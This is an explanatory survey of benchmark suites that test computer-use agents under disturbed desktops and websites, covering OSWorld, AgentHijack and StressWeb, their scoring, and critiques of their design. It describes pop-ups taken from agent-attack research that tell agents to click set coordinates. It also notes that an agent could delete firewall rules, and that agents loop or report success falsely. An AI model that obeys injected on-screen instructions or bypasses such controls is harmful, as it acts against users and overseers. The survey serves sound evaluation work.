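# Perturbation Suites for Testing How Computer-Use Agents Cope with Changed Environments

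## What a perturbation suite is and what it changes

A perturbation suite is a set of tests that measures how well a computer-use agent copes when its environment changes. A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software by reading the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. The suite tests the agent on a task under ordinary conditions (the clean run), then on the same task with a deliberate change to the environment (the perturbed run). Such a change, called a perturbation, might be shrinking the screen image, opening an unrelated application or making a click fail. The difference between clean and perturbed runs, over many tasks, indicates how far the agent's performance depends on a tidy and predictable computer.

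Most of these suites date from 2025 and 2026. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* that some agents by then solved more of the standard desktop tasks than the human baseline. But those tasks usually start with only the relevant software open and run without interruption, while ordinary computers have message pop-ups, slow pages and forgotten windows.

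### The agent loop and OSWorld

A computer-use agent works in a loop. At each step it receives the user's instruction, a screenshot and some record of earlier steps. A multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text, chooses an action, such as clicking a particular pixel or pressing Ctrl+C. A controller program carries out the action, the software reacts, and the agent receives a new screenshot. The loop ends when the agent declares the task done or impossible, or when it reaches a step limit.

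Much depends on grounding, which is finding the screen position of the element the agent has chosen to act on. An agent can correctly choose the "Save" button and still click twenty pixels to the left of it.

Several suites build on *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark introduced with 369 tasks on Ubuntu Linux. The tasks use everyday programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. The OSWorld project lets groups leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, so some results cover 361 tasks. The project released a successor, OSWorld 2.0, in June 2026.

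Each OSWorld task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. Before the task starts, the benchmark restores the machine to a snapshot, a stored copy of its complete state. It then downloads the files the task needs and runs set-up commands, for instance to open a presentation at page five. A configuration file lists all of this, so the designer of a suite can add one change to the set-up and keep the rest the same. But Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark, found that about 10% of tasks rely on live web data, which can change between the clean run and the perturbed one.

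Once the agent stops, a "getter" function extracts evidence from the machine, such as a saved spreadsheet, and an evaluator function compares it with the expected result. For a task about deleting Amazon's cookies, the getter reads the browser's cookie store and the evaluator checks that none from Amazon remain. The score depends only on the end state, so an agent that opens three wrong menus after a pop-up and then recovers gets the same score as one that closes the pop-up and carries on.

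The agent can also choose how it reaches the end state. Epoch AI estimates that a terminal alone is enough for about 15% of OSWorld tasks, and that in another 30% commands and Python scripts can replace much of the clicking. A subtitle across the desktop hardly affects an agent that edits a spreadsheet with a script. An agent can therefore score high under visual perturbations because it interprets the altered screen well or because it rarely needs the screen.

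### Three places where a change can enter

Xie and colleagues describe a task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step on incomplete information. The state is everything true of the machine at a given moment, including its files, windows, settings and network connection. The observation is what the agent receives, usually a screenshot. It never contains the whole state, since a document may be hidden behind another window, for example. The actions are the clicks and keystrokes the agent can make. The transition function gives the next state based on the current state and the chosen action. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues treat this function as random because the same click on the same screen can have different results.

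*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a suite built on OSWorld's tasks, uses this model to describe a perturbation as a change to the observations, transitions or states that leaves the instruction, goal and available actions the same.

A subtitle changes only the observation. The AgentHijack code draws a line of text, such as "Choose a Song to Play", near the bottom edge of the screenshot before passing it to the agent. The virtual machine itself contains no subtitle, so a click on the words lands on whatever is underneath, and no action can remove them. This kind of perturbation tests perception and grounding, but it cannot test whether the agent would think of closing the music player.

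A stray click changes what follows an action. At a chosen step, by default the third, the AgentHijack code clicks a random button on the interface. The next screenshot may show a menu that the agent did not open, and the agent has to work out that its last action was not the cause. *MobileBench-OL* (2026), a benchmark for phones, changes what follows an action more directly, by blocking the agent's action before the device receives it or by executing the action twice.

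An extra application is a change to the state. Before the agent's first action, the AgentHijack code launches a program the task does not need, such as the code editor VS Code, which may cover the window the task does need. The program is really running, so it stays in every later screenshot until the agent minimises or closes it. The designer also has to check that the evaluator works on the altered machine.

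Not all suites sort perturbations by point of entry. Sun and colleagues file the extra application under "visual disruptors" because of its effect on the agent, even though their code alters the machine. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a suite for web agents, sorts perturbations by the stage of the agent's work they disturb: perception, action selection or execution. Sorting by point of entry is useful in practice because it shows whether the agent can remove the disturbance or only work around it.

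### What makes a perturbation a fair test

A lower score after a perturbation is informative only if little else has changed. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a suite for web and mobile agents, keeps the user's instruction, the intended outcome and the success criterion the same with and without the perturbation. The wording of the instruction must stay fixed as much as the scoring. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote OSWorld instructions to make the success criteria explicit, the average success rate of an agent running on GPT-5 rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, although the desktop was unchanged.

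The task must also remain solvable. OSWorld gives an agent credit for declaring a task impossible only on the roughly 8% of tasks designed to be impossible. If a perturbation makes any other task impossible, an agent that correctly reports this scores zero and is counted as lacking robustness. Checking that tasks are still solvable guards against this. Wu and colleagues inspected their altered environments by hand to confirm that the original functions still worked. Bai and colleagues had computer science graduate students attempt the tasks, and the students passed every checkpoint in the clean setting and all six perturbed ones.

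The students needed 7.0 steps on average in the clean setting and 10.3 when actions randomly failed. StressWeb allows 100 steps, so the extra steps made no difference there, but under a tight limit the same perturbation could make a solvable task unsolvable. The check therefore has to show that the task can be solved within the agent's own step limit.

This condition also has to hold for each agent separately. In one AgentHijack perturbation, Sun and colleagues lock the screen before the task begins. They include the machine's password in the prompt for general-purpose models such as GPT-4o, but not in the prompt for the UI-TARS models, which ByteDance trained specifically to operate interfaces. GPT-4o can use the password to unlock the screen, while UI-TARS has almost no way past it, so comparing their performance losses partly measures which models were given the password.

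Finally, the change should be independent of the agent under test. Wu and colleagues call their noise "exogenous", meaning that it comes from outside the agent. A rule such as "click a random button at step 3" qualifies because it applies to every agent alike, but a rule that covers whichever button the agent is about to click does not. Even a fixed rule can affect agents differently, because by step 3 an efficient agent may have almost finished while a slow one is still opening the file.

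### Everyday disturbance and attack

This independence also separates perturbation suites from tests of security. The distinction comes from image recognition. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a version of the ImageNet object-recognition test with corrupted images. It has 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity, for a total of 75 variants. Later work adopted the practice of grading disturbances by strength instead of only switching them on.

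They defined corruption robustness as an average. For a classifier f, a picture x with the correct label y, and corruptions c drawn from a set C chosen without reference to f, it is the expected value over C of the probability that f(c(x)) = y. Adversarial robustness is a minimum, the probability that f(x + δ) = y under the worst small distortion δ that an opponent can tailor to f.

Perturbation suites for computer-use agents aim to measure average performance, unlike attacks, such as a web page with hidden text telling the agent to send the user's files elsewhere. Pop-ups have features of both. The default pop-up in AgentHijack mentions a new extension and includes an instruction to click at given coordinates. Sun and colleagues took the method of drawing it from a 2025 paper by Zhang, Yu and Yang on attacking agents with pop-ups. The text is fixed in advance and not tuned to a particular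 model, so it passes the test of independence. But it also gives the agent an instruction, unlike a subtitle or a resized screenshot. The agent's score may therefore fall because the pop-up distracts it, because it follows the instruction, or both.

### An early desktop test

The 2024 OSWorld paper already included a small perturbation experiment. Xie and colleagues picked 28 tasks on which their agent did relatively well, succeeding 50.79% of the time. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-4V with Set-of-Mark, which draws numbered boxes around the elements on the screen so the model can choose one by number instead of guessing its coordinates. At the start of each task, the researchers moved the application's window, shrank it to its minimum size, or opened irrelevant programs and maximised them.

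Xie and colleagues report that the agent's success rate fell by over 60% and up to 80%. These must be relative falls, since the rate started at 50.79%, and they would leave the agent succeeding on roughly 10% to 20% of attempts. The agent could sometimes switch to the right window but failed to maximise it and got stuck on other things.

The figures are dated, since GPT-4V with Set-of-Mark solved only 11.77% of the whole benchmark, far below current agents. If the 50.79% comes from the same runs used to select the tasks, the selection also inflates the effect, because agents tend to score lower when tasks chosen for their good results are rerun, even without perturbations.

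In the same paper, Xie and colleagues shrank the screenshots themselves for a tenth of the tasks. With screenshots alone, performance improved as resolution rose. With the numbered boxes, only the reduction to 20% of the original width and height clearly hurt the results. The reduction to 40% improved them, so a larger perturbation does not always do more harm.

### Counting successes over repeated attempts

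An agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, even without a perturbation. Suites therefore often run each task several times and summarise the results in one of two common ways. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It comes from code generation, where a program can test several candidate solutions and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, which is closer to what matters for tasks such as booking someone's flight.

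If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimates, with C(n, k) standing for the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, are:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks four times each, and k is 2. Four attempts contain six possible pairs. On a task with two successes and two failures, exactly one pair consists of two successes and one of two failures, so pass^2 is 1/6 and pass@2 is 5/6. On a task with four successes, both are 1. Now let a perturbation reduce the first task from four successes to two, while the second stays at two:

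| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average success | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 75% | 91.7% | 58.3% |
| Perturbed | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 83.3% | 16.7% |

On the same eight perturbed attempts, the agent's score falls by about a tenth under pass@2 but by more than two thirds under pass^2. A suite that reports only pass@k can therefore make an agent look robust when it has become less consistent.

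Even without perturbations, agents solve far more tasks at least once than they solve every time. On OSWorld, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that the agent framework Agent S3, running on GPT-5, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts and about 36% all ten times. The gap remains in newer models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave agents 507 tasks in business workflows and ran each twenty times. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once (pass@20) and 17.60% all twenty times (pass^20). Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.53%.

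Such figures also depend on the estimator. GPT-5.2 succeeded on all twenty attempts at 44 of the 507 tasks, which is 8.7% by the formula above. *One Success Isn't Reliability* uses a different estimator and reports 11.75%.

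## AgentHijack: nine configurable disturbances on a Linux desktop

The subtitle, the stray click and the locked screen described above are three of the nine disturbances in AgentHijack, which Sun and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They applied each disturbance separately to OSWorld's 369 tasks, producing 3,321 perturbed tasks. At each step, an agent received only the instruction, a screenshot of a 1920 × 1080 desktop and up to 15 earlier screenshots.

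A file in YAML, a plain-text format for settings, holds the parameters. Researchers can edit it to change the wording of a pop-up or the timing of a click. Sun and colleagues used these values:

| Disturbance | Default | Variants they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 960 × 540 pixels, "OK" button, message about a new extension | Two other messages |
| Resolution | Screenshot scaled by 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
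| Marks | 50 red stars, size 20 | Other numbers, shapes and colours |
| Subtitle | White 48-point text, 40 pixels from the bottom edge | Other texts and positions |
| Extra application | VS Code, opened before the first action | None |
| Accidental click | One click at step 3 | More clicks; steps 6 and 12 |
| Window minimisation | Once, at step 3 | More often; steps 6 and 12 |
| Blocked network | From before the task starts | None |
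| Locked screen | From before the task starts | None |

### How the disturbances work

The pop-up algorithm draws a window at a random position within a permitted region of the current screenshot. By default, the window covers a quarter of the screen, and its message contains the coordinates of its own top-left corner. No setting limits the pop-up to a particular step. As published, the algorithm draws one on every screenshot and picks a new random position each time, so the window can move around as the agent works.

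It is unclear whether the pop-up may cover buttons. In the list of defaults, the "overlap" setting is on, with a note that this allows the pop-up to cover them. In the algorithm, though, turning it on makes the program look for the largest area free of interface elements and shrink the pop-up to fit. Turning it off lets the pop-up start anywhere in the bottom-right quarter of the screen, where a window of the default size would nearly always run over the edge. This matters because an agent can ignore a pop-up in an empty area, but one covering the "Save" button hides a control the agent needs.

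For the marks, the same setting works as the note describes. The stars can land on buttons, and fifty of them cover at most about 4% of the screen. Like the subtitle, the resolution disturbance edits only the picture, shrinking it to 960 × 540.

The other five disturbances act on the virtual machine. If VS Code is already open, the extra-application algorithm launches the first program that is not running from a list of eight, so the extra application can differ between tasks. By default, the accidental click avoids buttons that belong to another application. The program minimises all windows at once by pressing Windows+D.

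Blocking the network takes more care, because the test program runs outside the virtual machine and sends it commands over the network. Sun and colleagues therefore use firewall rules that allow traffic within the virtual machine, traffic to the host computer and connections that are already open, and drop everything else. An agent with administrator rights could delete these rules from a terminal, but few users would want an assistant to do that. To lock the screen, the test program presses Windows+L before the agent's first action.

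### Results by disturbance

The team tested nine models, all released in 2024 or 2025 and since surpassed. Three of them show how much the results differ. UI-TARS-1.5-7B had the highest clean score of the nine, Gemini-2.5-Pro was one of the better general-purpose models, and Llama-3.2-90B-Vision-Instruct was the weakest. The figures are success rates in percent.

| | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Llama-3.2-90B |
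|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 24.21 | 8.11 | 3.97 |
| Pop-up | 10.28 | 5.20 | 0.77 |
| Half resolution | 11.69 | 6.98 | 1.64 |
| Marks | 23.31 | 6.64 | 1.93 |
| Subtitle | 22.75 | 6.28 | 1.87 |
| Extra application | 19.25 | 2.76 | 1.59 |
| Accidental click | 22.54 | 4.61 | 1.45 |
| Window minimisation | 20.84 | 2.78 | 0.00 |
| Blocked network | 22.02 | 7.02 | 1.45 |
| Locked screen | 10.48 | 7.81 | 1.64 |

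Pop-ups, the locked screen and halved resolution each cut UI-TARS-1.5-7B's successes by more than half. Together they account for nearly three quarters of the points it lost across the nine disturbances. The other six each lowered its success rate by 0.9 to 5 points. The smallest of these drops is about three tasks and could be due to chance. Sun and colleagues' conclusion that even minor disturbances can do substantial damage holds for this model with pop-ups, but hardly with 50 red stars. Their 18.74% average for the model under disturbance includes the clean run; without that run, the average is 18.13%.

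Gemini-2.5-Pro had different weaknesses. It lost about two thirds of its successes when a second application was open or when the windows disappeared, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost a fifth and a seventh, respectively. The locked screen hardly affected Gemini-2.5-Pro. A suite with only pop-ups and resolution changes would therefore have missed its worst problems.

A disturbance can also reverse the ranking of two models. On clean desktops, UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 24.21% and the older UI-TARS-72B-DPO scored 22.38%, but with pop-ups UI-TARS-1.5-7B fell to 10.28% and UI-TARS-72B-DPO to 15.51%. UI-TARS-7B-DPO, which scored only 16.20% on clean desktops, also beat UI-TARS-1.5-7B when there were pop-ups, scoring 13.09%.

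The Llama column supports few conclusions. Its clean score amounts to about 15 tasks and its pop-up score to about three. When a model starts this low, a large relative loss reflects only a handful of tasks, and the differences between scores are too small to show which disturbances are worse than others.

### Three patterns of failure

From recorded runs of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, Sun and colleagues describe three ways in which the agent went wrong.

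One problem is poor grounding when the screen image changes. With marks, a subtitle or a smaller screenshot, the agent's clicks landed beside their targets, and with a second application open it worked in the wrong window. AgentHijack also counts pop-ups as a grounding problem, because the agent clicked on a pop-up although the button it needed was in full view. That looks more like distraction or obedience to the pop-up's message than bad aim, so better grounding might not fix it.

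Another pattern is that the agent misreads events it did not cause. In one run, it was creating a Python file when the accidental click opened a menu. It then turned to the menu and tried to save the file, which did not exist yet. In another, its window disappeared and it assumed its own previous action had caused this.

The remaining pattern is failing to detect that the environment was broken from the start. With the network blocked or the screen locked, the agent kept trying until its steps ran out. Part of this comes from the test itself. The prompt for general-purpose models states that the internet connection is good and instructs them not to give up easily. UI-TARS-1.5-7B may have had no proper way to give up. TMLR Group, the Hong Kong research group behind the suite, lists the model's available actions in the model card for *AgentHijack-Agent*. They include waiting and declaring the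 task finished, but not declaring it impossible.

The recorded runs are examples, and Sun and colleagues do not count how many failures fit each pattern. The patterns are useful for deciding what to look for in an agent's logs, but they do not show which weakness causes the most failed tasks.

They also built AgentHijack-Agent to counter all three. In it, an "action generator" chooses each action, and an "onlooker" compares the screenshots before and after the action and writes a short description of what changed. That description should help the generator recognise a menu it did not open. The onlooker also checks the first screenshot for signs of a locked screen or a missing connection. By default, both roles use the same model, a version of UI-TARS-1.5-7B that the team trained further by reinforcement learning. During this training, the model attempted a task several times under different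 visual disturbances and learned from the attempts that succeeded.

### Strength, wording and timing

Sun and colleagues varied the strength of four disturbances: the scale of the screenshot, the number of marks, the number of accidental clicks and the number of times the windows disappeared. Success declined gradually as each increased, both for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and their own agent. This supports grading disturbances by strength, as ImageNet-C did for images.

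Changing the wording of pop-ups and subtitles made the scores fluctuate. However, all three pop-up messages ask the agent to click. One presents the click as a way to complete the task, and another offers a gift. Comparing them therefore can't separate the effect of being distracted by a pop-up from the effect of obeying it. A pop-up with no request, such as a notice that the battery is at 80%, would be a good control. Counting how often agents click on the pop-up would also help, since the published table gives only task success.

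Sun and colleagues give the step limit as 15 in the task definition and the description of the timing tests, but as 10 in the experimental set-up. The "late" accidental click comes at step 12, so it would never happen under a limit of 10. If the main results used 10 steps and the timing tests used 15, the two sets of scores are not comparable, because recovering from the same disturbance uses a larger share of a 10-step run.

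Late disturbances can also look harmless because some runs end before they occur. If an agent finishes a task in five steps, a click scheduled for step 6 or 12 never happens, but the run still counts as a success under disturbance. Even a click at step 3 may come too late in the shortest tasks. A suite should record whether the disturbance occurred in each run and report the runs where it did separately.

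### Editing the picture or changing the machine

Like the subtitle, the pop-up exists only in the screenshot, so a click on its "OK" button goes to whatever is underneath. The agent wastes a step if that is an empty part of a document, but if it is a real button, the agent presses it without seeing it and may spoil a task it would otherwise have completed.

The right response is therefore to ignore the pop-up. On an ordinary computer that is often wrong, since many dialogs block the application until the user answers them. Sun and colleagues write that their trained agent dismisses pop-ups correctly, but the published algorithm leaves nothing to dismiss. The agent can learn from these pictures to work around the window, and that habit might make it do worse when it has to answer a real dialog about saving changes. We can learn something about distraction from UI-TARS-1.5-7B's pop-up score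 of 10.28%, but very little about whether the model can close a window.

The pop-ups come from research on attacks, which adds to the difficulty, and one of the settings is still called "attack_position". A window with instructions for the agent to click at exact coordinates is rare in daily computer use, because a person doesn't need the pixel position of a notification's corner.

Drawing on the screenshot still has advantages. It works the same way with every application and doesn't change files or windows, so the evaluator works as before. Subtitles and marks lose little realism, because a person usually can't click away a film's subtitles either. The loss matters more for anything the agent should be able to close, move or answer. To test recovery from pop-ups, a designer should open a real window in the virtual machine and check that closing it lets the task continue.

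### When a smaller picture moves the click

The resolution disturbance shrinks the screenshot but leaves the machine's display at 1920 × 1080. The test program therefore has to convert the coordinates the agent picks in the screenshot into coordinates on the display.

Suppose a "Save" button is at (1480, 300), counting pixels from the top-left corner of the display. At scale 0.5, the agent receives a 960 × 540 pixel picture with the button at (740, 150). An agent with perfect aim answers (740, 150), and the test program must divide both numbers by 0.5 to recover (1480, 300). If it passes them on unchanged, the click lands 740 pixels too far left and 150 pixels too high, and the test wrongly attributes the miss to the agent.

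In general, for a scale α and a target at (x, y), an unconverted click lands at (αx, αy) and misses by (1 − α)√(x² + y²) pixels. For the same button:

| Scale | Size of picture | Button in picture, and where an unconverted click lands | Miss in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1440 × 810 | (1110, 225) | 378 |
| 0.5 | 960 × 540 | (740, 150) | 755 |
| 0.25 | 480 × 270 | (370, 75) | 1133 |

The miss is smallest near the top-left corner, so an agent might still open a menu there while missing everything on the right. The miss also grows as the picture shrinks. A missing conversion could therefore explain the gradual decline in success that Sun and colleagues found, as could text that becomes harder to read.

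The mistake is easy to make because models report positions in different ways. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude, developers should apply the returned coordinates to the image they sent. Users of *gui-agents*, the software package for the Agent S framework, enter the size of their model's coordinate grid, which the installation page lists as 1920 × 1080 for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and 1000 × 1000 for UI-TARS-72B. On a 1000 × 1000 grid, coordinates are thousandths of the screenshot's width and height. The button above would be at about (771, 278) whatever the size of the screenshot, and the program only has to scale those coordinates to the real display.

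ByteDance's *Tutorial* on coordinates for UI-TARS shows how to convert the model's answer into a position in the image, which must then be converted into a position on the display. A usage guide on the code site RepoMind shows a function that writes the click command and takes the image's width and height as inputs, which the example sets to 1920 and 1080. If a test program passed the size of the shrunken screenshot instead, every click would land in the top-left quarter of the display.

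AgentHijack's published algorithm resizes the screenshot and returns it, but none of the paper's algorithms converts the agent's click coordinates back to the original scale. The code that carries out the agent's actions may still do this, so anyone reusing the suite should check there. A quick test is to replace the agent with a script that returns the exact coordinates of a button near the bottom-right corner of a half-scale screenshot, then record where the click lands.

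The scores do not settle the question. UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost 52% of its successes at half resolution and UI-TARS-72B-DPO lost 36%, which fits a fault that hurts models that give click positions in pixels more than models that give them as proportions of the screen. Training also hardly helped at half resolution, where AgentHijack-Agent scored 12.53%, less than a point above the model it started from, although it gained over 11 points with pop-ups. But Sun and colleagues show a run in which their agent hits its targets in the smaller image, which would be hard to explain if every click were misplaced. GPT-4o dropped only from 5.38% to 4.82%, but its score without disturbances is so low that few of its successes may have depended on accurate clicking.

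Even with correct conversion, this disturbance differs from lowering a computer's resolution. If a user switches the display to 960 × 540, letters stay roughly the same size in pixels but less fits on the screen, so toolbars fold away and a button may move below the edge of the window. In AgentHijack, the layout stays the same and letters shrink to half their height in pixels. This disturbance therefore tests whether an agent can read and click accurately in a coarse image, but not whether it can find a button that has moved. The results are useful to anyone who compresses screenshots to save money.

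### Locked screens and the team's own agent

With the screen locked, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's score fell from 24.21% to 10.48%, while Gemini-2.5-Pro's fell only from 8.11% to 7.81%. Gemini had the password in its prompt, but UI-TARS did not. Sun and colleagues describe the password as unknown to the agent in the failed run they show.

Oddly, UI-TARS-1.5-7B still succeeded one time in ten. It may sometimes have guessed the password, which is "password". It could also have earned points on OSWorld's deliberately impossible tasks, about 8% of the total, if the test program records a run that gets stuck as a declared failure.

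AgentHijack-Agent scored 20.15% on locked screens, nearly double. Its onlooker is told to look for exactly two faults, a login screen and a missing connection, which are the suite's only two environment errors. When it finds one, it reports the fault and asks for a restart, and in the runs that Sun and colleagues show, the agent then works "in the repaired environment". The other models had no such help. Noticing a fault and asking for help is good behaviour in an assistant, and a suite could reasonably reward it. But every agent would then need the same opportunity to ask, and the suite should score fault detection separately from task completion.

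The reported gains also mix general skill with robustness. AgentHijack-Agent beat UI-TARS-1.5-7B under all nine disturbances, but it also scored 3.59 points higher on clean desktops. Its gains with marks, subtitles and minimised windows were about the same size, so they show little added robustness. With half resolution, an extra application, an accidental click or a blocked network, its gains were smaller than on clean desktops, which means the disturbance lowered its score more than the original model's. The accidental click, for example, lowered UI-TARS-1.5-7B's score by 1.67 points and AgentHijack-Agent's by 3.43, even though the onlooker's descriptions were meant for such events. Robustness improved most clearly with pop-ups, where the loss fell from 13.93 points to 6.29.

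Even that comparison needs test tasks that were not used in training. TMLR Group trained the model on 128 tasks from the benchmark, and the published results do not separate these from the rest. If each of the 128 comes from a different OSWorld task, the model had trained on more than a third of the 369 OSWorld tasks before the test.

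## StressWeb: disturbing what a web agent sees, chooses and executes

AgentHijack adds disturbances to existing tasks. Bai and colleagues built the websites for StressWeb themselves, so they can also alter a page's code and how its buttons respond. They wrote the tasks first, then used an automated pipeline to generate working websites with the pages, stored data and controls those tasks need. People checked the sites and fixed small errors.

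The ten websites include a shop, a calendar, an email client, a ride-hailing service and a cloud file manager. Together they have 149 tasks. Running each task in one clean setting and six perturbed ones gives 1,043 evaluations.

At each step, the agent receives the page's HTML, the current screenshot and the previous two, and a history of its actions and their outcomes. It can identify a click target through the HTML, for instance as the button with the text "Submit", or by coordinates, which are a fallback under the prompt's instructions.

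### Two settings for each stage

Bai and colleagues disturb each of the three stages of the agent's work in two ways:

| Stage | Setting | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Visual distortion | Text changes size; elements rotate and move |
| Perception | Page-code noise | The code contains fragmented text, decoy elements and altered attributes |
| Action selection | Announced double click | Some controls need a double click, and the page says so |
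| Action selection | Unannounced double click | The same controls need a double click, but a single click only selects them and no notice explains why |
| Execution | Failed actions | Clicks and text entries fail at random, with probability 0.35 |
| Execution | Pop-ups | Windows with varying messages interrupt the task until the agent deals with them |

Each perception setting leaves the agent at least one of its two sources of information, the page's code and the screenshot. An agent that clicks "the button with the text Submit" can find it in the code even when the button is tilted and out of place, and an agent that aims by coordinates can ignore hidden decoys. A designer would have to withhold the code to test whether a model can read a distorted page. The prompt template already allows for agents that work from screenshots alone.

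Bai and colleagues separate failed clicks from remapped clicks, even though both enter at the same point by changing what follows an action, because the agent has to respond to them differently. After a random failure it should click again, but under the double-click rule another single click achieves nothing. The agent can tell the two apart by looking for the selection mark and by counting failed clicks. At a failure probability of 0.35, six clicks in a row fail only about 0.2% of the time, so after six failures the agent has good reason to try something else.

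### Checkpoints and partial credit

Each task has several checkpoints, such as reaching the right page, filling in the required fields and triggering the intended action. The test program records the page's state after every action, and a script written for the task checks it against the expected conditions. The agent's claim to have finished doesn't affect the score.

Partial credit helps show where an agent failed. If an agent whose clicks sometimes fail opens and fills in the order form but never submits it, the agent probably did not detect that its last click had no effect. If a pop-up stops it before the form opens, it misses all three checkpoints. But checkpoints often depend on each other, so an agent loses more points to an obstacle at the start of a task than to the same obstacle near the end. The team also derived its checks from an expected sequence of pages, so an agent that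 takes another valid route could miss one.

The checkpoint pass rate is the share of checkpoints an agent passes, which can differ from the share of tasks it completes. Suppose there are ten tasks with four checkpoints each. An agent that passes three checkpoints in every task scores 75% but completes no tasks, while one that completes seven tasks and passes no checkpoints in the other three scores 70% on both measures. Bai and colleagues call their checkpoint figures "success rates", although their main table doesn't report full-task success. The checkpoint figures can't be compared with AgentHijack's.

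A newer web suite, BreakingWeb, reports both. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran each of 519 tasks with and without a perturbation, on seven websites of their own. If the task is to mark five emails as read, an agent that marks four gets partial credit but fails the task. An agent also loses points for changing an unrelated email. Across six agents, the perturbations lowered the share of tasks passed by 22.9 percentage points. When Yin and colleagues counted half marks as a pass, the drop was still 16.6 points, so most of the loss did not come from near misses.

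### Results for eight models

The StressWeb results date from early 2026, and newer models have overtaken all eight. The figures are checkpoint pass rates in percent.

| | Clean | Visual distortion | Code noise | Failed actions | Pop-ups | Announced double click | Unannounced double click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.4 | 54.8 | 57.9 | 54.0 | 50.3 | 38.3 | 33.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 59.3 | 53.7 | 55.2 | 51.3 | 49.0 | 39.4 | 28.9 |
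| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.5 | 45.7 | 52.4 | 47.5 | 45.2 | 31.6 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 49.6 | 45.5 | 39.8 | 29.0 | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0 | 41.6 | 51.5 | 47.7 | 42.3 | 39.0 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 52.7 | 44.9 | 49.2 | 43.4 | 40.9 | 26.5 | 24.8 |
| GLM-4.6V | 46.7 | 38.3 | 42.1 | 40.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0 | 38.5 | 40.9 | 39.7 | 38.5 | 26.0 | 24.1 |
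| Average | 53.9 | 45.8 | 49.8 | 46.1 | 43.0 | 31.3 | 26.2 |

Bai and colleagues give the clean average as 54.3%, but the eight scores in their table average 53.9%.

Every model scored lower in every perturbed setting. Code noise lowered scores the least, by 4 points on average, and the unannounced double click lowered them the most, by nearly 28. The order of the settings between those two depends partly on how strong each perturbation was. The team tested each at only one level, which they describe as moderate, but there is no common scale for matching a failure probability of 0.35 to an amount of rotation. At a probability of 0.7, failed actions might well have lowered scores more than pop-ups did.

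The agents coped better with failed actions than Bai and colleagues' summary suggests. If every action has a 35% chance of failing, an agent that never retries would complete seven actions only 0.65⁷, or about 5%, of the time. It would pass about a quarter of the checkpoints if there were one after each action. The eight models kept 86% of their clean score on average, so they must usually have noticed that nothing had happened and tried again.

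In the clean setting, the models used 62 steps on average and missed almost half of the checkpoints, while computer science students completed the same tasks in an average of seven steps. Part of the difficulty may lie in turning an intention into a command, for example when the agent describes a button in a way that matches nothing in the code. If so, the perturbed settings add a disturbance for an agent that already has trouble issuing commands.

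### Loops and false reports of success

The step counts, averaged over the eight models, and the appendix on repeated actions show how the agents failed. An action counts as a repeat when the agent takes it twice in a row with the same parameters.

| | Agents' steps | Students' steps | Runs with a repeat | Longest chain of repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 62.0 | 7.0 | 58.4% | 54 |
| Visual distortion | 63.7 | 7.0 | 72.5% | 44 |
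| Code noise | 63.5 | 7.0 | 61.7% | 64 |
| Failed actions | 66.5 | 10.3 | 83.2% | 28 |
| Pop-ups | 73.4 | 9.7 | 69.1% | 32 |
| Announced double click | 87.0 | 7.8 | 96.6% | 65 |
| Unannounced double click | 90.7 | 7.7 | 96.0% | 92 |

(The appendix labels one row only "Perturbed". By elimination it must be the pop-up setting.)

Under the double-click rule, almost every run contained repeated actions, and the number of repeats roughly tripled, from 1,599 in the clean setting to 4,874 without a notice. One agent issued the same action 92 times in a row. Bai and colleagues conclude that agents keep acting on a wrong idea of how the interface works and ignore the feedback. The long chains support this, but the share of runs with a repeat doesn't distinguish good behaviour from bad, because repeating an action is the right response when actions fail at random. The longest chain in the random-failure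 setting was shorter than in any other setting.

Because runs are limited to 100 steps, the averages understate how many extra steps the perturbations would otherwise cause. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 97.7 steps under the unannounced rule, so most of its runs must have reached the limit or come close to it. The paper's text reports that GPT-5.2 needed over 60 extra steps in this setting, but its table lists 66.4 steps without the perturbation and 95.7 with it, an increase of about 29.

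Bai and colleagues describe a second pattern in which agents give up early, with GLM-4.6V and GPT-5.2 as examples. The evidence is thin because the two models' average step counts fell by less than three steps, if they fell at all.

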